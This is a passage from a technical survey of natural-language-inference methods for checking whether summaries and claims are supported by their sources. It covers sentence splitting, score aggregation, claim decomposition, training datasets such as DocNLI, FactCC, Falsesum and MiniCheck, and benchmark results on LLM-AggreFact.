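The simpler version of the method keeps the highest score in each column, which comes from the document sentence that best supports that summary sentence. Here the highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their mean, 0.67, is the score for the summary. Without the unsupported sentence it would be 0.985. (Tobias Falke and colleagues had already used this rule in 2019 to rank summaries.)

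A mean is poorly suited to the requirement that the source support every claim. A threshold of 0.5 would accept this summary, and a summary with nine well-supported sentences and one invented one would score about 0.9. Taking the lowest of the column maxima would give both summaries a low score. On SummaC's benchmark, however, the minimum averaged 68.8% balanced accuracy and the mean 72.1%, probably because the minimum rejects a faithful summary whenever the classifier misses the support for a single sentence. A better classifier makes that less likely. When Schuster and colleagues used their own classifier and had it recheck the best evidence, the minimum scored 0.2 points higher than the mean.

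The highest score in a column can also be a fluke, so SummaC's other version uses all the scores. It counts how many of a column's scores fall into each of several bins of equal width. With five bins, the column for the first summary sentence becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. The full version uses 50 bins. A small learned layer turns these counts into one score per summary sentence, and the method averages those scores as before. The layer was trained on 10,000 of the artificially altered news examples that Kryściński and colleagues made.

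The benchmark combines six datasets of machine-written news summaries, in which the share of consistent summaries ranges from 7% to 91%. SummaC's developers used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each dataset. The learned version averaged 74.4%. QuestEval, which generates questions from both texts and compares the answers, was the best method without NLI and averaged 69.4%. The learned version had trained on artificial examples from Kryściński and colleagues, and it scored 89.5% on their test pairs. On another dataset it scored only 64.7%, while the simple version scored 70.4%.

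Comparing every pair of sentences is also slower than classifying the whole document at once. Both versions processed about 430 documents a minute on one graphics processor, while a whole-document classifier processed 6,200.

### Shorter pieces or better training data?

*SummaC* also reports results for pieces of different sizes, using two classifiers. One was trained only on MultiNLI, and the other was also trained on VitaminC, the dataset of Wikipedia edits that change a fact. The figures are balanced accuracy. The learned version can't be used on an unsplit document because it needs several scores to count.

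| Document pieces | Summary pieces | MultiNLI, simple | MultiNLI, learned | With VitaminC, simple | With VitaminC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4% | – | 72.1% | – |
| Whole | Sentence | 57.4% | – | 73.1% | – |
| Paragraph | Whole | 59.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Two sentences | Whole | 64.0% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 71.3% |
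| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| Sentence | Whole | 58.7% | 61.1% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

Splitting both texts raised the MultiNLI classifier from 56.4% to about 73%, an improvement similar to the one Mishra and colleagues saw when they split news articles. In its main results, SummaC reports 61.3% for a MultiNLI-trained RoBERTa on whole texts, which would make the gain about 12 points instead of 17. Comparing single document sentences with whole summaries worked badly, because one sentence can rarely support a three-sentence summary.

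The classifier also trained on VitaminC scored 72.1% without splitting. Under the simple rule, it did best when comparing each summary sentence with the whole document. Its lead with the learned rule is under two points, and some of that may come from the rule's extra training on news examples.

So a classifier doesn't need long premises in training to do fairly well on news articles. Schuster and colleagues count an average of 43 tokens per premise in VitaminC and 28 in MultiNLI, both far fewer than in a news article. VitaminC's contrasting pairs train a classifier to rely on the one detail that matters, which could plausibly help with long texts too. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the MultiNLI classifier used RoBERTa as its encoder and the VitaminC classifier used ALBERT.

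The choice of corpus matters even when every premise is a single sentence. These are SummaC's results for large encoders:

| Training data | Simple version | Learned version |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| MultiNLI | 70.9% | 73.0% |
| VitaminC | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| MultiNLI and VitaminC | 72.1% | 74.4% |

SNLI comes last in both columns. The SNLI and MultiNLI classifiers use the same encoder, so the gap of 4 to 11 points between them should come from their training data. *SummaC* attributes the gap to the difference between captions and news. SNLI's same-photo rule is a less likely cause, because it mostly turns neutral pairs into contradictions, and SummaC uses only the entailment score.

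### Finding the evidence and checking it again

News summaries are a fairly easy case because the source is short and often puts the main facts first. Contracts are harder. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and paired each with the same 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." Annotators labelled every pair and marked the sentences or list items that determine the label. About 86% of the contracts exceed BERT's 512 tokens, and in 28% of pairs the evidence lies in separate parts of the contract.

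Schuster and colleagues tried two ways of using sentence scores on these contracts. Their *retrieve-and-predict* method runs the classifier on each sentence and finds the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score. If the larger of the two exceeds 0.5, its label is the verdict. Otherwise the verdict is neutral.

*Retrieve-and-rerank* adds a step that joins the $K$ most entailing sentences and the $K$ most contradicting ones into a short premise, then runs the same classifier on it. To reduce the effect of order, it does this twice, once with the entailing sentences first and once with the contradicting ones first, and averages the results. The classifier can then use the strongest evidence on each side together, in a premise not much longer than those it trained on.

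The table shows F1 on whole contracts. The general classifier had not trained on contracts.

| Classifier and method | Contradiction | Entailment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, retrieve-and-predict | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| General, reranked, $K=1$ | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| General, reranked, $K=5$ | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Also trained on contracts, retrieve-and-predict | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
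| Also trained on contracts, reranked, $K=1$ | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Koreeda and Manning's model, trained on contracts | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

Reranking helped the general classifier a lot but barely helped the contract-trained one. Splitting DocNLI's long premises into sentences had already doubled the F1, and reranking did not improve it further. Schuster and colleagues suspect that this is because of DocNLI's two-label format.

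The general classifier scored 0.78 on the marked sentences alone, but that test left out the neutral pairs, so the score can't be used to measure how much imperfect retrieval reduces accuracy. Koreeda and Manning made a fairer comparison by leaving out neutral pairs both with and without the marked evidence supplied. Supplying it raised the smaller BERT's F1 from 0.49 to 0.66 for contradictions, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 for entailments. Failing to find the evidence seems to hurt mainly when the contract contradicts the claim.

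The sentence-pair classifier was surprisingly good at finding relevant sentences in a document. In 61% of cases, the sentence it ranked first was one that the annotators had marked, compared with less than 1% for a sentence chosen at random. It also beat methods that look for sentences similar to the hypothesis. For the hypothesis that confidential information includes only technical information, one similarity method picked clauses about how the recipient may use confidential information. Those clauses are on the same topic but don't show whether the hypothesis is true. The classifier gave its highest contradiction score to the clause that defines confidential information as "any information of whatever form".

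### The cost of taking the highest score

In the same contract, the sentence with the highest *entailment* score for that hypothesis was the fragment "You the subject-matter expert". Any rule that uses the maximum score can be misled by flukes like this, and longer documents produce more of them.

Suppose a document doesn't support a claim, and the classifier wrongly finds entailment in a fraction $q$ of its sentences. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ sentences appears to support the claim is

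$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 1\%$, this is about 20% for the 22 sentences of an average SummaC document and 55% for the 80 sentences of an average contract. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on single sentences would therefore accept more than half of the unsupported claims about a contract. To keep the rate at 5% over 80 sentences, it could wrongly accept a claim on only about one sentence in 1,560. A stricter threshold lowers the rate, but a threshold tuned on short documents will be too lenient for long ones.

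Real errors aren't independent. If a claim's wording alone suggests entailment, the claim may score high against every sentence. Errors are then concentrated in fewer claims, so the share of claims with at least one error is lower than the formula gives. But 1% is probably too low an error rate for sentences about the same people and events as the claim.

The same arithmetic applies to contradictions. The checker in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a language model to split a response into short claims. The checker also divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, 31 in total, and runs an NLI encoder on every pair of claim and piece. A claim's score is its highest entailment score minus its highest contradiction score, and the checker flags the whole response if any claim scores zero or less. A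 response with five claims therefore involves up to 155 comparisons, each of which could produce a false contradiction.

It caught 96% to 100% of unfaithful news summaries, depending on which language model did the splitting, but 36% to 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. The same encoder applied to whole texts caught only 52% of the unfaithful summaries, and 17% of those it flagged were faithful. Oukelmoun and colleagues wanted a strict checker because they considered a missed error worse for an auditor than a false alarm. They acknowledge that they changed the claims and the source pieces at the same time, so either change could explain the improvement in recall.

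### When one sentence isn't enough

No rule for combining scores can help if no single sentence contains enough information to judge the claim. *SummaC* gives the example of a summary sentence that fuses two source sentences. Similarly, each source sentence alone is neutral toward the claim about the mayor's sister's company, so the method wrongly rejects it. Two-sentence blocks would help only if the two sentences were adjacent, which may be why using blocks raised the MultiNLI classifier's score by less than a point. Reranking could bring distant sentences together, but only if both first score high on their own, and a sentence that only names the mayor's sister probably wouldn't.

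Pronouns can make a correct claim look false. An article might introduce a councillor and say two sentences later, "She voted against the bridge." A classifier given only that sentence may label it a contradiction of the claim that the mayor voted for the bridge, especially if it was trained on SNLI to treat both sentences as descriptions of one scene. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that pronouns separated from the names they refer to cause false contradictions, and call them the main bottleneck in their system.

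Dialogue is full of such references. On summaries of conversations, their checker's best F1 was 0.36, with 78% of its flags wrong. Judging the whole conversation at once also did poorly, with an F1 of 0.29. Splitting dialogues made the MultiNLI model of Mishra and colleagues much less accurate.

In contracts, one clause often overrides another. Koreeda and Manning give the example of a clause that forbids the recipient to disclose confidential information to anyone, "except its employees or partners". A classifier that misses the exception will conclude that the contract contradicts the claim that employees may see the information. When the exception was in the same sentence as the rule, their best model's balanced accuracy was 66%, compared with 84% on pairs of contract and claim without such an exception. When it was elsewhere, sometimes pages away, balanced accuracy was 45%, compared with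 85%. The 45% is unreliable because only 6% of those pairs have the rarer label, and the model got all of that 6% wrong. Still, 44% of the contracts contain at least one such distant exception.

Retrieve-and-predict handles distant exceptions badly because it scores the rule and the exception separately and keeps only the higher score. Reranking can put both in one premise, which may be part of why it helped on contracts.

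Koreeda and Manning also expected models to be less accurate when a contract uses a term it defines elsewhere, such as "Representatives" in a clause that allows them access. They found no drop in accuracy, but none of the pairs that depended on a definition had the rarer label, so a model could have scored well by always predicting the common one.

### Splitting the claim as well

A summary sentence can contain several claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 "and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". Its system splits the sentence at "and", then replaces the "He" at the start of the second half with Einstein's name. A checker can then judge each half against its own evidence. Researchers call these minimal statements "atomic claims" and call the splitting "claim decomposition".

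Splitting a compound claim should keep a checker from accepting all of it when the source supports only part. In the council story, the checker would judge "the council approved the bridge" and "the vote was unanimous" separately, and only the first would pass. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this kind of error in its own system where decomposition had left a complex statement whole.

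Splitting claims into parts and checking each one hasn't reliably improved accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested this on several fact-checking datasets, whose claims typically split into two to four parts. GPT-4's results hardly changed and those of smaller specialised checkers were mixed, while splitting took two to four times as much computation. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites other studies in which the benefit depended on the length of the input and the strength of the checker. It proposes using the checker's confidence, which closely tracked accuracy in the paper's tests, to decide how finely to split.

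More recent results with large models are no more encouraging. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three decomposition methods with judging the whole claim directly, on short but complex claims with the evidence supplied. Each model did both the splitting and the checking. The figures are F1 scores.

| Method | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
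| Whole claim | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| TriQua | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| VeriScore | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| RefChecker | 81.1% | 81.5% |

Decomposition did worse than direct judgement mostly because it rejected supported claims. A wrong verdict on one part is enough to reject the whole claim, so small error rates add up, as they do for a summary with several claims. Part of the gap may come from flaws in the test data, since Liu and colleagues checked 50 errors by hand and traced many to wrong or ambiguous labels. The test also suits direct judgement because the checker doesn't have to search for evidence. When a checker must find its own evidence, a narrow claim might make a better search query.

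Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that splitting helps only if each part comes with its own evidence. They gave Qwen3-14B compound claims from Twitter rumours, along with news articles:

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with human verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
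| Parts with human verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.549 |

Matching the evidence to the parts helped only when the model also received the correct verdict on each part, which a real checker would have to predict. Without those verdicts, splitting with matched evidence did slightly worse than not splitting. On two other datasets, where Akhter and colleagues had neither verdicts nor matched evidence, splitting reduced F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 and from 0.737 to 0.725, though the smaller drop could be due to chance.

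Apart from *MiniCheck*'s mixed results for small checkers, these experiments concern large language models. A classifier trained on SNLI or MultiNLI has more to gain from splitting, because it was trained on short hypotheses. In SummaC's granularity experiment, splitting summaries into sentences raised the MultiNLI classifier's score by as much as 12 points. It is still unclear whether splitting those sentences into atomic claims would raise it further.

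### Making each claim stand alone

The language models that split claims make few obvious mistakes. Of 410 claims checked by hand in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), one misstated the original and 13 made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers about animal health, found problems in 11 of 120 passages. Correcting them changed the scores of those passages by 0.07 on average, and the average score of all 120 by 0.006.

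*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a rarer but potentially more harmful mistake, in which the splitting model replaces what a passage states with what it learned in training. If a summary contained a wrong date and the model corrected it, the checker would approve a claim that the summary never made. The paper doesn't measure how often this changes a verdict. Oukelmoun and colleagues' system guards against such replacements by instructing the model to copy claims word for word, but the copied claims keep every unresolved pronoun.

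Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it stands alone. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that a reader can understand the claim in isolation and that it means the same there as it did in context. A reader can understand "France has a population of 64.5 million" in isolation, but its meaning may have changed if the original gave the figure for 2026 and excluded the overseas departments.

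Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) point out in *DnDScore* that adding the missing context works against splitting. Their example starts from "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema", in a text about Quentin Tarantino. Splitting yields "He was a director", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. Rewriting it as "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director" supplies the name but brings back the false decade, so a checker will reject the claim even though Tarantino is a director. They therefore give the checker both versions and ask only about the short one. TriQua handles the same problem by storing the date and other conditions separately from the core claim, so that one wrong detail lowers the score only partly.

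How sentences are split and rewritten, and whether the checker sees the context, change the results a great deal. Wanner and colleagues scored the same machine-written biographies by the share of claims that a reference source supports. The share averaged 33% when the claims were not rewritten, 46% when they were rewritten to stand alone, and 62% when the sentences were rewritten before splitting and the checker also received the context. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. Rewriting before splitting can repeat an easy fact, such as that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, in several sentences, and each repetition counts as another supported claim.

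The source's sentences also contain unresolved pronouns, like the "he" that stood for B.B. King, so they need the same treatment as the summary's. Schuster and colleagues suggest rewriting the premise sentences to stand alone, but they didn't test this. Doing so would mean rewriting the whole document instead of a few claims, and a model that replaced a pronoun with the wrong name would put a false statement into the evidence.

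## Does training on longer premises solve the problem?

Developers can train the classifier on whole documents instead of splitting them up to suit it, but labelled pairs are hard to get. When Kryściński and colleagues hired people online to check claims against whole news articles, agreement between the annotators (Fleiss's kappa) was only 0.16, compared with at least 0.60 in SNLI. Most document-length training data therefore comes from software that reworks existing text. For example, Mishra and colleagues turned exam questions into hypotheses.

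### Turning summaries into training pairs

*DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) combines five existing datasets into 942,314 training pairs, more than twice as many as MultiNLI has. The sources are ANLI, whose premises are short paragraphs; SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions that other researchers had already converted into statements; and three collections of news articles with human-written summaries. DocNLI has two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", and the second covers both neutral and contradiction.

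An article and its real summary make an entailed pair. To make a non-entailed pair, software alters the summary in one of three ways. In one example, the article reports that Britain's Serious Fraud Office has abandoned an investigation into three businessmen. The first method hides eight words of the summary and fills the gaps with BERT's predictions, so the summary says that the "Serious financial Office" has launched the investigation. The second swaps five names or dates, which produces the phrase "Petrofac-based oil consultancy The Serious Fraud Office". The third replaces a sentence with one written by a text generator, such as one in which a spokesman refuses to confirm or deny an inquiry.

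Damaged summaries often read oddly, and a classifier can learn to recognize them without using the article. Yin and colleagues noticed this in the first version of their dataset and added two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, the premise is a damaged summary plus an extra sentence, and the hypothesis is the same damaged summary alone, so the pair is entailed. In the second, the premise is a damaged summary and the hypothesis is the real summary, so the pair is not entailed. A classifier then gains little from knowing whether a hypothesis is damaged. After training on data that included these pairs, a RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses had an F1 of 0.22 on the test set, barely above the 0.20 for random guessing.

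However, the fix may not work for every selection of the data. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a model on DocNLI hypotheses alone and got 78% accuracy, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common label. Most DocNLI premises have fewer than 150 words, partly because the extra pairs added many summaries as premises. Schuster and colleagues measured an average of about 530 tokens, but a minority of much longer articles raises that average.

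A bigger weakness for checking summaries is that the fake summaries were altered too heavily. Yin and colleagues read 200 of them and found that the changes had left none of them true. Real summarisers more often get a single detail wrong.

### Why did a model that truncates its input win?

Yin and colleagues compared RoBERTa, which accepts 512 tokens, with Longformer, a variant that can accept 4,096. They ran Longformer with a limit of about 1,300. On a dataset of documents, RoBERTa's F1 was 0.61 and Longformer's was 0.44, despite Longformer's longer input.

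The models also differed in size. Yin and colleagues used the large version of RoBERTa but had only enough memory for the base version of Longformer. On short pairs, where a longer input is no advantage, RoBERTa led by 1.9 points on a two-label version of MultiNLI and by 2.9 points on a set of science questions after the models were trained directly on those tasks. The gap on DocNLI was about 17 points. Size probably doesn't explain all of that gap, though a smaller model may fall further behind on a harder task.

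Longformer's training is another likely reason it did worse than RoBERTa. Each graphics processor handled only one Longformer example at a time, and Yin and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to look for better settings. RoBERTa also lost less to truncation than the name "DocNLI" suggests, because most of the premises were short. When Yin and colleagues varied Longformer's input limit, its F1 generally rose with the number of tokens. This suggests that the longer input helped Longformer and that it did worse than RoBERTa for other reasons.

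Training on DocNLI helped more with questions about stories than with fact-checking. On MCTest, which has multiple-choice questions about short fictional stories, a RoBERTa model trained on DocNLI answered 90.0% of the smaller test set correctly, compared with 75.4% for one trained on MultiNLI. On claims from FEVER, the scores were 88.8% and 86.6% respectively. The longer premises may not be the reason for the improvement on stories, because DocNLI also contains tens of thousands of converted reading-comprehension questions and MultiNLI contains none.

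### Errors made by rule and by model

Kryściński and colleagues' million training examples, known as FactCC, each start from a single sentence of a news article. For a consistent claim, software keeps the sentence as it is or rewords it by translating it into another language and back. For an inconsistent claim, it adds or removes a "not", or swaps a pronoun, a number or a name. One swap turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The software also repeats or deletes random words in all the claims to prepare the classifier for clumsy machine writing.

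These rules can produce only the kinds of mistakes their designers thought of. Most of the trained classifier's errors were on claims that violated common sense, which people spot easily but can't readily write rules to produce. The claims the rules generate also stay close to the article's wording. Utama and colleagues found that a model trained with FactCC data did little better than chance on summaries that copied most of their words from the source. It had learned to apply the word-overlap shortcut to whole documents, so it labeled nearly all of these summaries consistent.

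Their alternative, Falsesum, has a language model write the errors. Suppose a human summary reads "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges." Software lists the people, things and actions mentioned in the article, shuffles the list and blanks out the summary's subject and verb. The language model learns to restore the original sentence. To create an error, the software removes the right answers from the list, so the model has to fill the blanks with something else from the article. Here it wrote a fluent and plausible but false sentence, "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." In a second mode, the model invents a detail that the article doesn't contain.

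The model sometimes writes a true sentence by mistake. Utama and colleagues read 200 of the supposedly false summaries and found that 14% of those with rearranged facts and 19% of those with invented ones were consistent. In one case, the original summary was that cocktail sales had risen by more than 10% in two years, and the "false" version was that cocktails had "soared in popularity". Still, Falsesum's labels are harder to guess from the hypothesis alone than those of the other two datasets. A RoBERTa given only the hypotheses reached 69% accuracy on Falsesum and 82% on FactCC, where guessing would score about 50%.

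Utama and colleagues then trained the smaller RoBERTa on MultiNLI plus 100,000 examples from one document-length or paragraph-length dataset at a time. The table shows its average score on four tests of news summaries. Three use balanced accuracy, and the fourth measures how often the model ranks a consistent summary first.

| Training data | Input | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whole article | 51.4% |
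| MultiNLI | Article split into sentences | 66.6% |
| MultiNLI and ANLI | Whole article | 53.2% |
| MultiNLI and DocNLI | Whole article | 55.4% |
| MultiNLI and FactCC | Whole article | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI and Falsesum | Whole article | 74.2% |

Adding ANLI or DocNLI, which both have longer premises than MultiNLI, barely improved on MultiNLI alone. Utama and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in length may not be the main problem, which counts against the conjecture of Mishra and colleagues. The datasets that helped contain errors like those a summariser makes. They also come from the same collection of news articles as most of the test summaries, so part of their advantage may come from the similar style. But adding DocNLI, which also draws heavily on that collection, gained only four points.

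### Claims that need two sentences

The training data for *MiniCheck* targets a different weakness, difficulty combining facts from separate sentences. One of its two methods starts with a claim written by a person and generates a document to support it. If the claim were that the mayor's sister's company won the bridge contract, GPT-4 would first write two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "Ruiz Construction won the bridge contract" and "The mayor's sister owns Ruiz Construction." It would then write a passage that mentions both facts without drawing the conclusion. The passage and the claim form a pair labeled as supported.

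For the unsupported pair, GPT-4 writes a new passage that leaves out one of the two sentences. It then checks that the new passage no longer supports the claim, because another part of the passage might supply the missing fact. As in VitaminC, the same claim appears with both labels.

The other method uses real documents. GPT-4 summarises a third of a document in one sentence. Software then deletes the sentences of that third one by one, and GPT-4 decides after each deletion which facts in the summary still have support. It also checks the summary against the other two thirds, which may mention the same facts.

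All these labels depend on GPT-4. Three people relabelled 40 examples from each method and settled their disagreements. Judged against the agreed labels, the automatic labels were right 80% and 78% of the time. Single annotators did somewhat better, at 85% and 88%. In one doubtful case, a couple lived in a village after their marriage, but it was unclear from the passage whether they had married there.

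The two methods together produced only 14,000 examples, with passages averaging 189 and 164 words. These passages are shorter than the exam passages in RACE and much shorter than a news article. Yet Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, came within a point of GPT-4 in the 2024 comparison after training on them and 21,000 ANLI examples. Careful construction seems to have mattered more than length. A model trained on a simpler dataset, in which GPT-4 inserted errors into one-sentence news summaries, did worse than chance on claims that need two sentences to verify.

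### From entailment to general consistency checkers

By 2022 there were many kinds of checker, each tested on its own data. *TRUE* compared them on the same data, and its results were part of the reason MiniCheck's developers considered ANLI good training data for checkers. To make a more general checker, AlignScore trained one RoBERTa model on 4.7 million examples from several tasks.

*MiniCheck* also introduced the benchmark LLM-AggreFact, which at first combined ten datasets and now has eleven. Each pairs documents with claims that people have labelled supported or unsupported. Machines wrote most of the claims, as summaries of news, interviews and council meetings or as answers to questions. A system's score is its balanced accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. These are the results from 2024, with costs for about 13,000 claims:

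| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold tuned for each dataset | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed, from *TRUE* | 11 billion | 1,697,000 | 61.0% | 62.9% | $7.39 |
| SummaC, learned version | 60 million | 381,000 | 62.1% | 71.3% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4,700,000 | 70.4% | 72.2% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 355 million | 35,000 | 72.6% | 73.8% | $0.20 |
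| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | 75.1% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | – | 75.3% | – | $107 |

Tuning SummaC's threshold recovers nine points, most of its deficit. But people seldom have labelled data from their own domain to tune on, so a checker that works at a threshold of 0.5 is more useful. The largest NLI-trained model in the table did worst of all, although its training set was almost fifty times the size of MiniCheck's.

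### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Newer systems score higher than all of these. A later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters scores 77.4%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a model with only 1 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When trained to answer without reasoning, the same model scored 57.5%.

In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer to a closed question and write no text. They resemble NLI classifiers in form, though those with published sizes are far larger. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that such models held the top five places on the leaderboard in mid-November, led by nimble-v4-max at 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own commercial system, which combines two decision models with a frontier language model, also scored 79.5%.

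The overall gain since 2024 is smaller than AI's progress in those years might suggest, and it is very uneven. The table compares scores on the original ten datasets and on four of them individually.

| Dataset | GPT-4 (2024) | MiniCheck, Flan-T5 (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the original ten | 75.3% | 74.7% | 78.4% |
| Wikipedia claims and their cited sources | 80.4% | 72.2% | 87.1% |
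| Long answers to everyday questions | 83.1% | 85.2% | 89.0% |
| News articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* | 66.7% | 69.9% | 67.6% |
| Answers to experts' questions | 59.2% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

On news articles, where NLI classifiers first failed, the 2024 MiniCheck still beats all six systems with the highest published averages. The best single model on this dataset's leaderboard, at 70.1%, is FactCG, a small checker whose developers used knowledge graphs to improve its training data, according to *InFi-Check* (2026). Nobody has made much progress on the experts' questions.

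### Small verifiers or large language models?

Checking every sentence of an answer takes many calls to the checker. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, verifying an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a decision model, on the same 495 claims. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, and Jev cost about five cents.

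GPT-6 Astra and Jev had almost the same balanced accuracy, at 73.8% and 73.3%. These figures are comparable only with each other, since Jev gets 78.7% on the full test set. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 14%. Hobbs and Hinson found the same difference on a larger sample of 2,992 claims. Their frontier model caught 79.5% of unsupported claims and accepted 79.7% of supported ones, while the two decision models caught about 67% and accepted about 89%. Balanced accuracy hides this difference because it averages the two rates. For a user who mainly wants to stop invented details, the frontier model is clearly better, though a stricter threshold on the cheap model might close some of the gap.

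Do Rosario and Atef also tried using Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and sending the remaining claims to GPT-6 Astra. This cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand claims with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, sending the same share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence did little to predict which of its verdicts were wrong.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) put nine worked examples in the prompt, and nearly every large language model they tested improved. OpenAI's o1 performed best. On two datasets of claims that require several steps of reasoning, it had F1 scores of 75.1% and 85.3%, compared with 59.3% and 74.9% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

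Better training data can narrow that gap. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on ANLI, then trained a second version on ANLI plus 25,200 machine-generated claims, each based on a chain of linked Wikipedia articles. The extra data raised F1 on the same two datasets, from 58.5% to 66.0% and from 75.6% to 81.0%. Having the model write out its reasoning made no difference in their tests. This seems to conflict with the 20-point effect in *ThinknCheck*, unless writing out reasoning matters mainly for very small models.

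### Do longer input windows help?

A longer input window prevents truncation but still leaves in the irrelevant text, which lowered accuracy in Khan and T's experiments even when the whole document fit in the window.

Hobbs and Hinson provide the best recent figures on document length. They sorted the LLM-AggreFact test claims by the length of the source:

| Source length (words) | Claims | Decision model A | Decision model B | Combined system |
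|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 8,524 | 80.2% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| 200 to 399 | 11,185 | 78.5% | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| 400 to 799 | 6,056 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 75.8% |
| 800 and over | 3,555 | 74.7% | 74.3% | 77.4% |

The single models score about six points lower on the longest sources than on the shortest, a much smaller drop than that of the MultiNLI classifiers, which fell to chance on whole articles. The effect of length itself could be larger or smaller than six points, because each row contains a different mix of datasets and some datasets are harder regardless of length.

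Long claims also remain a problem. In the news dataset, each claim is a summary of several sentences. The combined system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and decision model A caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson, who had AI agents read the errors, attribute about half of the system's new successes on this dataset to checking the summary one sentence at a time. The frontier model did nearly as well without splitting the summaries. It scored 75.0% on a sample of them, compared with 77.1% for the combined system.

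### What SNLI and MultiNLI still contribute

The most direct evidence comes from SummaC's experiments, where adding MultiNLI to VitaminC raised the score by less than two points. Utama and colleagues kept MultiNLI in every mix they tried, so their results don't show what it adds.

The DeBERTa version of MiniCheck shows that a good checker doesn't need to be trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. Its only labelled training data were ANLI examples and the 14,000 GPT-4 examples, yet it beat AlignScore, which was trained on more than a hundred times as much data. The two corpora still influenced it indirectly, because MiniCheck uses only the ANLI examples that models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI had misclassified. The Flan-T5 version is weaker evidence, because Flan-T5's developers had already trained it on a large collection of tasks that includes both corpora.

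How much NLI data helps seems to depend on the size of the model. Removing MiniCheck's own examples and leaving only the ANLI ones lowered the Flan-T5 version's score from 74.7% to 59.9%. Tuning the threshold raised it to 69.1%, six points below the full model under the same conditions. The ANLI-only model could evidently tell many supported claims from unsupported ones, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama that Seo and colleagues trained on ANLI did much better, with an overall F1 of 81.1%, compared with 81.2% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. However, it also learned from reasoning written by a much larger Llama.

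### How noisy labels blur the ranking

Seo and colleagues checked the labels of 1,749 claims from LLM-AggreFact and three other benchmarks. They had four language models judge each claim, then kept the claims on which at least one model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three automatic judges accepted. People read the remaining 344 claims and found 117 with the wrong label and 159 that were ambiguous, together about 16% of the original 1,749. One ambiguous claim depends on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Seo and colleagues caution that the 16% rate may not hold for the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the claims before checking them.

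Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims moved MiniCheck from second of nine models, just ahead of o1, to fifth. The procedure probably favours large language models somewhat, because it checks for errors only where one of them has produced a good argument against the label. The four models used to find errors were not in the ranking, but large language models tend to make similar judgments.

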